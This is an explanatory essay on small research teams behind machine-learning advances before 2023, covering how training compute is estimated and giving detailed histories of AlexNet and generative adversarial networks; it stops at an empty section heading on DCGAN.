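# Small teams behind landmark machine-learning advances before 2023

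## What counts as a small team and modest hardware

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Between 2012 and 2022, groups of about ten people or fewer produced several advances that still shape the field. AlexNet, an image classifier from the University of Toronto, won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. Generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, followed in 2014. In 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. From 2020, EleutherAI's volunteers built open counterparts to OpenAI's GPT language models, and in 2022 the image generator Stable Diffusion was released for anyone to download.

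A small team means a group of about ten people or fewer who did the core work, whatever organisation employed them. Modest hardware means computing equipment that a university group or a well-funded individual could obtain at the time. A team's small size is weak evidence that its hardware was modest, because even a team of eight may have had access to a company's data centre.

The words "at the time" matter in that definition because eight graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many multiplications in parallel) could be competitive equipment in 2013 but a hobbyist's machine a decade later. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a survey of how much computation well-known results had used, found that most of its entries from 2012 to 2014 ran on one to eight GPUs, and that large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. According to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database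 of AI models, the computation used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2018. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the main stage of training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

### Neural networks, training and running

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and sends the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, perhaps a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Researchers call the units in each layer neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells, and a weight is the strength of the connection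 between two units. In a network for images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. These detectors emerge in training and are not written by programmers.

A network's adjustable numbers are its parameters, and the stored set of them is called the weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines parameters as the mathematical objects that gradient descent can change during training. They usually stay fixed once the model is in use.

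Gradient descent is easiest to follow in a network with one parameter, a number w that multiplies the input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 2, the output is 4, which is too low by 2. The penalty, or loss, is the square of that error, 4. The slope of the loss with respect to w, found by calculus, is −8, so raising w a little will lower the loss. Gradient descent moves w a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 2.8, the output rises to 5.6 and the loss falls to 0.16. Real training repeats this over a very large number of examples and adjusts millions or billions of parameters at every step.

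Each repetition has a forward pass, which carries the input through the layers to an output, and a backward pass, which works back from the error to find the slope for every parameter. GPUs suit this work because nearly all of it is multiplication and addition, and many of the operations don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. Manufacturers developed these chips to draw the images in video games, so by 2012 anyone could buy one, although few machine-learning researchers had used them yet.

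Running a trained model, called inference, takes only the forward pass and leaves the parameters unchanged. A single use therefore takes far less computation than training, which is why publishing the weights matters. When a developer releases open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model without paying for the original training run. Other developers keep the weights private and offer access to the model over the internet.

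### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Computing speed is measured in FLOPs per second, and *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) notes that many papers use the abbreviation FLOPS for both. A multiply-add, which is a multiplication immediately followed by an addition, usually counts as two operations, so counting it as one halves the total.

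One method of estimation starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate of each chip × share of the peak achieved × training time

The third factor is needed because no training run reaches the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations must finish before others can begin. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that language models train at 20 to 60 per cent of the data-sheet speed.

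Suppose a university group trains a network on four GPUs for ten days. Each GPU has a peak rate of 10¹³ FLOP per second, close to the 2018 average in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, and the group achieves 30 per cent of it. Ten days are 864,000 seconds, so the estimate is

4 × 10¹³ × 0.3 × 864,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or about ten billion billion operations.

Papers often omit details this calculation needs. "Forty GPU-days" is an incomplete figure without the GPU model, because a recent card performs many more operations in a day than an old one. Even the GPU model may not be enough, because a chip can multiply short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones, so its peak rate depends on the number format. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives the example of a medical language model that took one week on one GPU. Its developers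 did not report the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

For language models built on the Transformer there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the 6 by counting operations. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, adding 4, because it computes the slope of the loss for both the weights of each layer and the inputs to that layer.

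Let the same university group train a small language model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens:

6 × 10⁸ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The group's four GPUs together deliver 1.2 × 10¹³ useful operations per second, so the run takes 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. Training a model a hundred times larger on a hundred times as much text would take ten thousand times the compute, or about 32 years on the same GPUs. The group can therefore test a small version of a design over a weekend but can't feasibly train it at full size.

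A group can run a large model that it could never have trained, because running a model takes far less computation than training it. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs 2 × 10¹³ operations to process a text of 1,000 tokens. One of the four cards could do that arithmetic in about seven seconds if it had enough memory to hold the weights, though fetching the weights from memory would add to the time.

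The shortcut assumes that a network uses each parameter once per token, which limits its use in several of the cases. Networks like AlexNet apply the same parameters repeatedly across an image, so the shortcut greatly underestimates their computation, and one has to count operations layer by layer or use the hardware method instead. Some language models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones belong in the formula. The formula also leaves out the extra computation that very long texts require. For ordinary language models the error is small. Erben and colleagues checked the shortcut against Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the shortcut and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

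*AI and compute* estimates the compute used by five older systems in two ways, from the hardware and from a count of operations. The two results differ by about 7 per cent for AlexNet and by about 40 per cent in the worst case, a Google project that trained thousands of networks to search for a better design. OpenAI claimed only that its figures were correct within a factor of two or three. They are accurate enough to show that one project used a hundred times the compute of another, but not to rank two projects of similar size.

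A bigger problem is that the usual compute figure covers only the final run, which may be much less than a small team needed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the EU's AI Act, under which a developer's legal duties depend partly on a model's training compute. The guidelines let developers leave out exploratory research and experiments whose results they discarded. That is sensible for a regulator, but a team with two GPUs that succeeds on its thirtieth attempt has needed machine time for all thirty, and the published figure will leave out the first twenty-nine.

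The compute figure can also overstate what a small team used. Epoch AI includes in a model's total the compute used to train any model it contains as a component, so a few people who build on someone else's network can be listed with a very large total, even though others did most of that computing.

### Ideas, demonstrations and copies

People call all five of these episodes breakthroughs, and the word covers achievements of quite different sorts.

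A new idea is a method that did not exist before. Generative adversarial networks are the clearest example. They train two networks against each other, one producing images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. The Transformer was also a new design, though the paper that introduced it also reported strong results in translation.

A demonstration changes what a field believes about an existing method. AlexNet was mainly a demonstration. Similar networks had existed for decades, but most image recognition specialists worked on other methods until AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin.

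A replication rebuilds a published system with the team's own code, data and training run. An open release makes a trained model's weights publicly available. EleutherAI did both with the kind of language model OpenAI had already built. Stable Diffusion is a mixed case because it was an open release of a model based on latent diffusion, a recent idea from an academic group.

These achievements need different hardware. Researchers can often show that an idea works at small scale, as the university group's one-day run suggests. A demonstration has to beat the best existing result on a test that sceptics accept, so the team needs hardware nearly as good as its rivals'. The cost of a replication depends largely on the original. Better methods and cheaper chips reduce that cost over time, and the later team benefits greatly from knowing that the approach works, but a model with a hundred times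 the parameters, trained on a hundred times the text, still takes ten thousand times the compute.

They also differ in how they affect the rest of the field. An idea or a demonstration can extend what any system can do, whereas a replication or a release mostly lets more people do what is already possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction about distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires an existing stronger model, so it cannot directly advance the best capabilities, but it can speed their spread. Anyone who treats EleutherAI and the inventors of the Transformer as the same kind of example will misjudge both what small groups can originate and how quickly they can catch up.

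### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to every case:

1. How many people did the core work?
2. How much hardware did they use, and for how long?
3. How did that compare with the largest projects of the day?
4. Which inputs did they borrow?

A paper's author list is an imperfect measure of team size because it may leave out engineers who built essential tools and include colleagues who gave advice. For hardware, the useful details are the type and number of chips and the length of the run, which we can use in the formulas above to estimate compute in FLOP.

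Old compute figures can mislead a modern reader unless they are compared with the largest projects of their time. The hypothetical ten-day run on four GPUs, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, would use about twenty times as much compute as AlexNet did in 2012, but less than a three-millionth of what Llama 3.1 405B used in 2024.

Borrowed inputs are the datasets, software, trained models, hardware and funds that a team used but did not create or pay for. Popular accounts tend to omit them, even though they affect what "small" means. Three people might succeed with a dataset that took others years to assemble, but three people starting from nothing could not have repeated that success.

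The five cases are on the list because they are famous, their makers published enough detail to answer most of these questions, and they include ideas, demonstrations and copies. Fame is a poor basis for a sample because it leaves out the small teams that tried something equally ambitious in the same decade and failed, and those whose good idea drew no attention until a large laboratory took it up. Nobody keeps a record of either group. OpenAI introduced a similar bias into its survey by picking results that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. It added that many noteworthy results had needed only modest amounts. The five cases can show that small teams were able to do such things before 2023, but not how likely any particular team was to succeed.

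## AlexNet and the 2012 ImageNet contest

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, held every year from 2010 to 2017, tested how well computer programs could label photographs. Each program chose from 1,000 categories, including leopards, mites and cherries, and could make five guesses per picture. The main score, the top-5 error, was the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong. In the official 2012 results, three people from the University of Toronto won with a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent. A team of seven from the University of Tokyo came second with 26.2 per cent. Oxford and a joint group from Xerox and the French institute INRIA finished less than one percentage point behind Tokyo.

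The three groups that finished behind Toronto used much the same approach. Their programs measured textures and colours by rules that researchers had designed, and a fairly simple classifier then learned from the measurements. The Toronto network, later called AlexNet after its main programmer, learned from the raw pixels.

### Three people and a home computer

The fullest account of who did what is the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), written with help from two of the three participants. Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student who believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, proposed the project. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train a network on ImageNet, which was far larger than any earlier set of labelled images. Krizhevsky, who was skilled at making programs run fast on GPUs, had already written cuda-convnet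 to train image networks on Nvidia cards, and he now extended it to use more than one card at a time. Geoffrey Hinton, their supervisor, was principal investigator. He summarised their roles as "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work", and said that he himself got the Nobel Prize.

Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. For about a year he adjusted the network's settings and retrained it until it beat its competitors.

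Most of that work came before 16 June 2012, when ImageNet released the contest's training images. Entries opened on 11 September (ImageNet, 2012). Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) that they had been practising on the 2010 contest, the only one whose test answers were public. On that test their network reached a top-5 error of 17.0 per cent, against 25.7 per cent for the best published result.

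It is unclear how many attempts the team made that year. A full training run took five to six days, so one machine running nonstop could have finished about 66 in a year. The file names of the two contest entries contain labels such as 131, 137 and 145, apparently one for each network in the entry. If those are serial numbers, the team tried more than a hundred versions, and many must have been small, cut short or run on other machines.

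### How the network turns pixels into a label

AlexNet takes a 224-by-224-pixel image with three colour values for each pixel. It passes these values through eight layers with weights, five convolutional followed by three fully connected, and outputs a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

A convolutional layer uses small filters, whereas in a fully connected layer every unit has its own weight for every input. A filter in AlexNet's first layer covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. The program multiplies the patch's values by those weights and records the sum of the products, which is high if the patch resembles the filter's pattern. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation, until it has covered the picture in a grid of 55 by 55 positions. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, the network needs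 to learn to detect an edge only once. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones. After some layers, max-pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

Filters take little memory to store but a lot of computation to run. The 96 filters in the first layer have about 35,000 weights but need about 105 million multiply-adds for each picture. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, all five convolutional layers hold about 2.3 million of the network's 60 million parameters, or 4 per cent. Despite this small share, they matter a lot for accuracy. When the team removed any one of the middle layers, the network's first guess was wrong about 2 percentage points more often.

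Each unit then applies a simple function to its sum. Many earlier networks used the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that flattens out for large positive or negative sums. Where the curve is flat its slope is close to zero, so gradient descent hardly changes the weights. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes

f(x) = max(0, x).

AlexNet used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so the slope stays at 1 however large the sum gets. In a test on a smaller set of images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached the same training error six times faster than one with an older function. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older functions.

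A network with 60 million parameters trained on only 1.2 million pictures can overfit, meaning that it memorises the pictures without learning anything that carries over to new ones. One of the team's two main defences against this was data augmentation, which makes extra training examples by altering existing ones. The program stored each picture at 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a random 224-by-224 square and sometimes mirrored it, which gave up to 2,048 overlapping variants of every picture. It also shifted the colours slightly. The computer's ordinary processor prepared these variants while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so this took no GPU time.

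The other defence was dropout, which Hinton's group had only recently developed. For each training example, the program switched off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half. This kept units from depending on particular other units, so each had to learn something useful in many combinations. After training, all the units stayed on and the program halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

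The whole network didn't fit in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia GTX 580 card, so Krizhevsky split it across two, with half the filters on each. The cards exchanged data only at certain layers to save time. For example, the third convolutional layer read results from both cards, while each half of the fourth and fifth layers read only from its own card.

The team compared this arrangement with a one-card network that had half as many filters in most convolutional layers. The two-card version's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower, and the error rate of its first guess was 1.7 points lower. The gain was useful, but the team's lead over Tokyo was almost 11 points, so a single card would very probably have been enough to win.

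### Why 15.3 per cent took seven networks

Short accounts of AlexNet often pair the 15.3 per cent error with the five or six days of training on two cards. The training time is for one network, and one network did not score 15.3 per cent. The paper's results section gives these figures:

| Entry | Training pictures | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.2 million from the contest | 18.2% |
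| Five networks, averaged | 1.2 million from the contest | 16.4% |
| One larger network | 15 million from all of ImageNet, then the contest set | 16.6% |
| Seven networks, averaged | Five trained on the contest set, two on both | 15.3% |
| University of Tokyo | Not a neural network | 26.2% |

Averaging helps because separately trained networks make partly different mistakes, so the others often correct one network's wrong guess. But training five networks for five and a half days each takes almost four weeks on one machine. The two extra networks first learned to sort the full ImageNet release of autumn 2011 into 22,000 categories, and one pass through those 15 million pictures takes more than twelve times as long as one through the contest set.

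The team declared the extra data, and the official results list both of its entries. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a later paper on the contest, gives 16.4 per cent in its table of teams and mentions 15.3 per cent separately. The winning score is 15.3 per cent, but 16.4 per cent better measures what the method could do with the contest's own pictures. Even the single network beat Tokyo's entry by 8 points. The Toronto entry also did better than Tokyo's in nearly all categories, according to the organisers' analysis on the ImageNet site.

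### Two estimates of the training compute

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the part of *AI and compute* that sets out its calculations, estimates the compute for one AlexNet run by both of the usual methods. The hardware method multiplies two cards by their peak rate of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second, by five and a half days (475,200 seconds) and by an assumed 33 per cent of the peak:

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

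The counting method starts from the network. One forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per picture. Doubling that gives separate operations, and tripling the result allows for the backward pass. The training set had 1.2 million pictures and the network went through it about 90 times:

0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ for this sum, probably because it used a less rounded figure for the operations per picture. The remaining gap of 2 to 7 per cent is within the uncertainty of "five to six days", which is about 9 per cent either way.

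At their full data-sheet speed, two GTX 580s would have performed 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in five and a half days, three times the counted total. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, timed an overclocked GTX 580 on the heaviest steps of a different network and got 0.8 to 1.0 × 10¹² FLOP per second, over half the data-sheet rate. An average of a third of the peak over a whole training run is therefore plausible. But the 33 per cent was OpenAI's standard assumption, and nobody had measured it on Krizhevsky's computer. If OpenAI had assumed 50 per cent, its hardware estimate would have been 7.5 × 10¹⁷. The close match between the hardware estimate and the count is therefore partly luck, and the count is the better evidence.

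The shortcut for estimating compute for language models does not suit a network that reuses its filters. With each picture treated as one token, it would give only 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a twelfth of the counted total.

None of these figures covers the whole project. Training the five networks behind the 16.4 per cent entry took about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Running continuously for a year, the same home computer could perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than sixty times the usual figure for AlexNet.

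### What other people had supplied

The data was the most expensive thing the team borrowed. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, wanted a collection of pictures covering every kind of object people commonly meet. Her previous collection had 9,000 pictures, which she had checked herself over a few months. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history based partly on Li's memoir, reports that she first planned to hire undergraduates and calculated that they would need more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, cut the estimate to two years. Li's laboratory paid three people to look at each of the 14 million pictures in the final collection, for a total of at least 42 million paid judgements. The cost nearly exhausted the laboratory's budget.

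The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this labelling "ghost work", a term that the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined for paid human labour hidden behind software. AlexNet's team of three does not include Li, her students or anyone who labelled the pictures.

In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a system that lets programmers use its graphics cards (GPUs) for general calculations, not just games. Investors saw little point in it. Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition in 2009. According to Understanding AI, Hinton then told Nvidia that he had just advised a thousand researchers to buy its cards and asked for a free one, but Nvidia refused.

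The design of the network was also old. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto, built convolutional networks that read handwritten digits, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to process cheques. A version he described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many parameters. Some of the earlier work came from a member of the AlexNet team, as Hinton had helped popularise backpropagation, the standard training method, in 1986. When a journal reprinted the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) added a prologue explaining that such networks had disappointed people in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had.

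The team's own contribution was the fast GPU code, the combination of methods and the year of tuning.

### DanNet and the size of the jump

Before AlexNet, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland built DanNet, a convolutional network trained on GPUs that, according to Hsu, won four image-recognition contests in 2011. Those contests used smaller datasets than ImageNet, and the results did not change the minds of computer vision researchers. DanNet's wins suggest that several academic groups could have used this approach by then, and that someone else might well have won on ImageNet within a few years if Krizhevsky had not.

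In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts estimated how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have matched AlexNet's improvement on the 2012 scores. The answer depends on how one measures progress, since cutting an error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent is harder than cutting it from 50 to 49. The estimate was three years using the raw error rate, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal. All three fall short of the ten years AI Impacts was looking for.

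This is weak evidence, because the contest had run only twice before. The "earlier rate" is the difference between two winning scores, and if that difference had been half as large, the same result would have equalled roughly twice as many years of progress. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve entirely ambiguous. It calculated the jump from the 16.4 per cent entry, which gives a slightly smaller jump than the winning score would.

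Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards. In their prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, taught nothing about how to design a vision system.

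### Google's 16,000 cores and the Stanford copy

Two gaming cards were modest hardware even in 2012. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a billion-parameter network that Google trained on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. Over three days, the network learned to compress and reconstruct unlabeled still frames from 10 million YouTube videos.

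The researchers then looked for units that responded to particular objects. The best one for faces told them from other pictures with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". When they retrained without the frames in which a standard program had detected a face, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent. Other units responded to human bodies and to cats, and the project became famous for the cats.

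Toronto's two graphics cards did a different job from Google's hardware. Google's network had to find its own categories in unlabelled pictures, whereas AlexNet was trained on pictures that people had already labelled, which accounts for some of the hardware Toronto saved. Google's network also learned separate weights for every position in the picture, while AlexNet reused the same filters across positions.

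Coates and colleagues, a group from Stanford and Nvidia, provided a closer comparison in 2013 by repeating Google's experiment on three servers with four gaming cards each. Their network had 1.8 billion parameters and trained in a couple of days. Its best unit for detecting faces reached 88 per cent accuracy on a similar test. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's hardware at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000. The lower figure probably refers to the three servers, because the group also built a system of sixteen servers with 64 cards, for which $20,000 would have covered only about $310 per card and left nothing for the servers themselves.

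The group trained a network with 11 billion parameters on the larger system, but its best units were worse at recognising faces, bodies and cats than those of the smaller network. The extra hardware did not improve results until researchers had a better method for using it.

The essay *The compute and data moats are dead* uses these two experiments to support a rule of thumb that work requiring a cluster one year can be done on a consumer machine the next. Its author admits that the rule is too optimistic. The Stanford team also had contacts and skills without which the reproduction would have taken longer. Andrew Ng worked on both projects, and Quoc Le, the first author of the Google paper, helped with the reproduction. The servers needed a specialised high-speed network, and the group's first GPU code ran at less than a third of the cards' peak speed until they redesigned the calculation.

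The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy also fell over the following years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of later designs until each reached that accuracy. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less compute. The exact factor depends on how long AlexNet is trained. Their copy had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30.

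Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, who had won the contest with two graphics cards, set up a company, DNNresearch, in the hope that a large firm would buy it to hire them. Google did so within months of the contest, for $44 million. The purchase included the rights to AlexNet's original source code, which the Computer History Museum published in 2025 after five years of talks with Google. The team had already made its GPU code public with the 2012 paper, so other researchers did not have to wait for the 2025 release.

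## Generative adversarial networks

A generative model learns from a collection of pictures, say of faces, and then produces new ones that could belong to the same collection. In early 2014 these models lagged well behind image classifiers such as AlexNet, which sort existing pictures into categories. One prominent type, the Boltzmann machine, needed a long chain of random steps to produce each picture, and researchers struggled to make it produce recognisable handwritten digits. That June, eight people at the Université de Montréal published a method that trains two networks against each other and then produces a picture in a single forward pass.

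### An argument at a farewell party

The most detailed account of the method's origin is Bauman's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), an interview with the paper's first author. Goodfellow had handed in his doctoral thesis and was writing a textbook. About two weeks before the deadline for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, he and a colleague had a farewell party at a Montreal bar.

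Some fellow students asked Goodfellow for programming advice on training a generator by comparing statistics of its pictures with those of real ones. The statistics included the product of every set of three pixels. A picture of 1,000 pixels has about 166 million such sets. (Goodfellow's offhand figure in the interview, a million, is closer to the number of pairs.) At four bytes each, the products take up about two-thirds of a gigabyte for one picture. A GPU of the time had about 1.5 gigabytes of memory, as he recalled in an earlier interview, The Batch's *Ian Goodfellow*, so he told the students that no clever programming would make their plan fit.

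Goodfellow suggested that a second neural network could learn which features to compare, perhaps a thousand. The students he was talking to replied that training one network was hard enough without training another inside every step. Goodfellow now calls that a fair objection. He also thinks drinking helped, because he might have dismissed the idea too early if he had been in the laboratory.

He tried it when he got home. For one network he reused an image classifier from an earlier paper, and for the other he used a reversed copy of it. The only new code carried the learning signal from one to the other. He also kept the earlier paper's settings, such as the layer sizes. Researchers often have to try dozens of combinations before a network learns anything, but these settings worked the first time. The program produced recognisable digits after two minutes of training according to the 2025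 interview, or "tens of minutes" according to the earlier one. In both accounts, the whole job took about an hour.

MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018) describes Goodfellow coding "into the early hours" that night, but he worked through a night later, while writing the paper. The article also omits the reused code and the years he and his colleagues had already spent on generative models.

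Goodfellow sent the digits to his laboratory and asked who wanted to write a paper with him. The co-authors worked on it for two weeks. Bing Xu, for example, trained the networks on faces. Frédéric Bastien, a laboratory employee, maintained Theano, the software library behind all the group's research. He rushed to finish a feature that the paper needed, but he is not one of its eight authors. At least nine people therefore contributed to the published experiments, although Goodfellow wrote the first working program alone.

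### How the two networks train each other

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture. The discriminator, D, takes a picture, x, and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on the same value function:

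V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first E is an average over real pictures, and the second is an average over generated ones. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. Suppose D gives a real picture 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. Then V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If G improves until D gives the generated picture 0.6, V falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or about −1.02.

Each round of training has two updates. The program first adjusts the discriminator's weights using a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones. It then generates a new batch and adjusts the generator's weights while leaving the discriminator unchanged. In this second update, the backward pass runs from the discriminator's output back to the pixels of the generated picture, which gives the change in each pixel that would raise the discriminator's score, and then continues into the generator.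 The generator therefore never receives a real picture, and everything it learns about the data comes through the discriminator.

Early in training, the generated pictures are obviously fake, so the discriminator D scores them near zero. At these scores, log(1 − D(G(z))) barely changes when the picture improves, so the generator G learns very slowly. The team therefore trained G to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has a slope 99 times steeper when D's score for a generated picture is 0.01.

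The best possible discriminator follows from simple counting. Suppose a particular picture has a probability of 0.3 in the real data and 0.1 in the generator's output. If D receives equal numbers of real and generated pictures, three out of every four copies of this one are real, so D should output 0.75. In general,

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data is the picture's probability in the real data and p_g its probability in the generator's output. Calculus gives the same answer. If D outputs y for this picture, the picture contributes 0.3 log y + 0.1 log(1 − y) to V. The slope of that expression is 0.3/y − 0.1/(1 − y), which is zero at y = 0.75.

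If the best discriminator scores a picture above one half, the generator produces that picture too rarely. For example, if only two pictures exist and the first has probability 0.3 in the data and 0.1 under the generator, the second must have probabilities 0.7 and 0.9. The best discriminator then scores the first 0.75 and the second about 0.44. This makes V, the quantity the discriminator maximizes and the generator minimizes, about −1.32. When the generator matches the data, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for both pictures and V falls to −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest possible V against the best discriminator, and that V reaches it only when the generator's probabilities match the data exactly.

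### Why training is unstable

The convergence proof in *Generative Adversarial Nets* assumes that training can change the probability of each picture separately. In practice, training changes the network's weights, and every weight affects many pictures. One referee objected in NIPS's published reviews that the result therefore had no bearing on realistic situations. In the conference version of the paper, Goodfellow and colleagues concede that the proofs do not apply to the networks they trained.

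In a GAN, each network's update changes the function the other is optimizing, whereas ordinary gradient descent minimizes a fixed function. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) illustrates the problem with a game in which one player changes x to lower V = xy while the other changes y to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = 0, y = 0, but with infinitely small steps the players circle that point forever.

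Steps of ordinary size move the players further from the balance point. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first update leaves x at 1 and raises y to 0.1. Their distance from the balance point grows by the same factor at every update, and after 100 updates it is 64 per cent larger than at the start.

The most common harmful result is mode collapse, in which the generator turns many random inputs into nearly the same picture. If D gives its highest score to one kind of picture, G can lower V by producing only that kind. D then learns to reject it, and G shifts to another. When Luke Metz and colleagues trained a GAN on several clusters of points, it cycled from one cluster to the next and never covered them all at once. Complete collapse is rare with photographs, but more often a batch shares a colour scheme or contains several views of the same dog. In 2016 Goodfellow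 thought mode collapse was probably the most important problem for GAN researchers to work on.

### Results and hardware in the 2014 paper

The team trained GANs on three collections of small pictures: the MNIST handwritten digits, the Toronto Face Database and CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs that Krizhevsky and Hinton had described in 2009. They scored each model by fitting a smooth probability curve to its generated pictures and measuring how much probability the curve gave to real pictures kept out of training, with higher scores being better.

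| Model | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| GAN | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |

The GAN scored highest on digits and second-highest on faces, where its gap to the leader was within the margin of error. The paper acknowledges that the scoring method works poorly for pictures with many pixels, so these scores are weak evidence of quality. For CIFAR-10, the paper shows sample pictures but no scores. Goodfellow told The Batch that those pictures "looked like crap", but in a new and exciting way.

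"Generative Adversarial Nets" claimed only that its images were at least competitive with those of the better existing models. One referee found the experiments basic but recommended acceptance. Another thought the paper might not yet be strong enough for NIPS, but the conference accepted it.

The paper acknowledges computing resources from Compute Canada and Calcul Québec, which provide shared computers to researchers. It does not report how many GPUs the team used or how long the networks trained, so the compute behind the published results cannot be estimated. A rough estimate for the first night is 6 × 10¹³ to 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, assuming Goodfellow trained for 2 to 30 minutes on a card about as fast as one of AlexNet's, running at a third of its peak speed. One AlexNet run took at least 500 times as much.

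The team relied heavily on existing data, methods and software. Other researchers had assembled all three datasets, and the team used dropout and rectified linear units, as AlexNet had. The Montreal laboratory and its collaborators had developed Theano and a second library, Pylearn2. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the Canada Research Chairs programme funded the work, and a Google fellowship supported Goodfellow.

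### From DCGAN to company hardware

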